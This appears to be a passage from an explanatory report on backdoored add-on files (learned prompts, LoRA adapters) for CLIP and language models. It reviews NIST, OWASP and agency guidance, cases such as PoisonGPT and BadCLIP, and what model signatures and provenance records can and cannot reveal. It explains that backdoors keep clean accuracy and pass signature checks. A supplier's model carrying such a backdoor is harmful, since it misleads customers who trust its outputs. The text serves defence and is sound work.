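NIST says that poisoning attacks are hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs control over training. It gives three real examples: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In each case, attackers exploited a system that kept learning from data users submitted. That setup is closer to joint training than to a supplier delivering a poisoned file, and none of the examples involved a learned prompt or an adapter.

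OWASP describes some of its cases as actual attacks, including PoisonGPT, in which people changed a language model's parameters and published it on Hugging Face. It presents its two malicious adapter cases only as scenarios. Help Net Security describes BadBone as a laboratory demonstration and says researchers have no record of it in deployed systems.

The lack of reported cases suggests these attacks aren't common, but it is weak evidence that nobody has tried them. A good backdoor leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged, so a victim who sees an occasional wrong answer would probably assume it was an ordinary mistake.

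### Official guidance on add-on files

NIST's section on supply-chain attacks covers poisoned data and pre-trained models rather than separate add-on files. NIST warns that ordinary vulnerability scanning doesn't detect poisoned behaviour, and says that designing models to resist supply-chain poisoning is a critical open problem. In the meantime, it suggests treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the harm from bad outputs.

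For a CLIP classifier, this could be done by running plain CLIP with a hand-written prompt alongside the add-on and sending disagreements to a person. This might catch a backdoor that depends on the add-on, but not a trigger that also works on plain CLIP. It would also produce many false alarms on tasks where the add-on greatly improves accuracy. None of the studies of CLIP add-ons described here tests this.

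OWASP specifically names malicious LoRA adapters as a risk. It recommends choosing trusted suppliers, keeping a signed list of components, checking signatures and hashes, and testing models for the customer's intended use. It also warns that a supplier can fine-tune a model to pass published benchmarks. The advice is for language models, but most of it applies equally to CLIP.

Cyber security agencies from eight countries revised their joint guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), in March 2026. The revision adds advice on testing AI data in quarantine and on testing performance to verify that models behave as expected. Quarantining the data could help a company that trains its own prompt on images from many suppliers. A performance test on clean images alone will not reveal a backdoor.

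### What a signature proves

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign AI models:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the package.
2. The publisher lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key.
3. The user recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key.

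If the check succeeds, the user knows that the holder of the key signed these exact files. A company that trains a poisoned add-on can also give it a valid signature. The signature would help investigators prove where the file came from, but only after someone had found the backdoor.

Google (2025) says that signing lets users trust a model if the training infrastructure is trustworthy, but in BadCLIP's scenario, the attacker runs the training.

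It also matters which files the signature covers. The table applies to a user who knows the publisher's real key and checks the signature each time the model starts.

| What happens | Does a signature on CLIP alone reveal it? | Does a signature on CLIP and the add-on reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the CLIP weights after release | Yes | Yes |
| The supplier trains a backdoor into the add-on | No | No |
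| An outsider replaces the add-on after delivery | No | Yes |
| A hosting company switches prompts on its own server | No | No, because the customer can't check the files |

Maruseac and colleagues' format can cover several files as a unit, so a supplier could sign the CLIP weights, the add-on and the list of class names together. If a security firm then tests that package, the customer can confirm that they are running the same one. The class names should be included because changing them can change how a backdoor behaves, as the TrAP tests with different wordings of "Bus" showed.

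A signed record of how the supplier made the add-on would provide more information. Google (2023) recommends SLSA, a specification for such records, because a signature alone "cannot answer every question" about a model. The record lists everything that went into the file, which for an add-on would include the training images and code. An inspector could look for poisoned images or repeat the training, which takes little compute for a text prompt. Because training involves randomness, the repeat can produce different numbers even if the supplier was honest, so a mismatch wouldn't prove cheating. The customer could still use the inspector's clean prompt instead of the supplier's.
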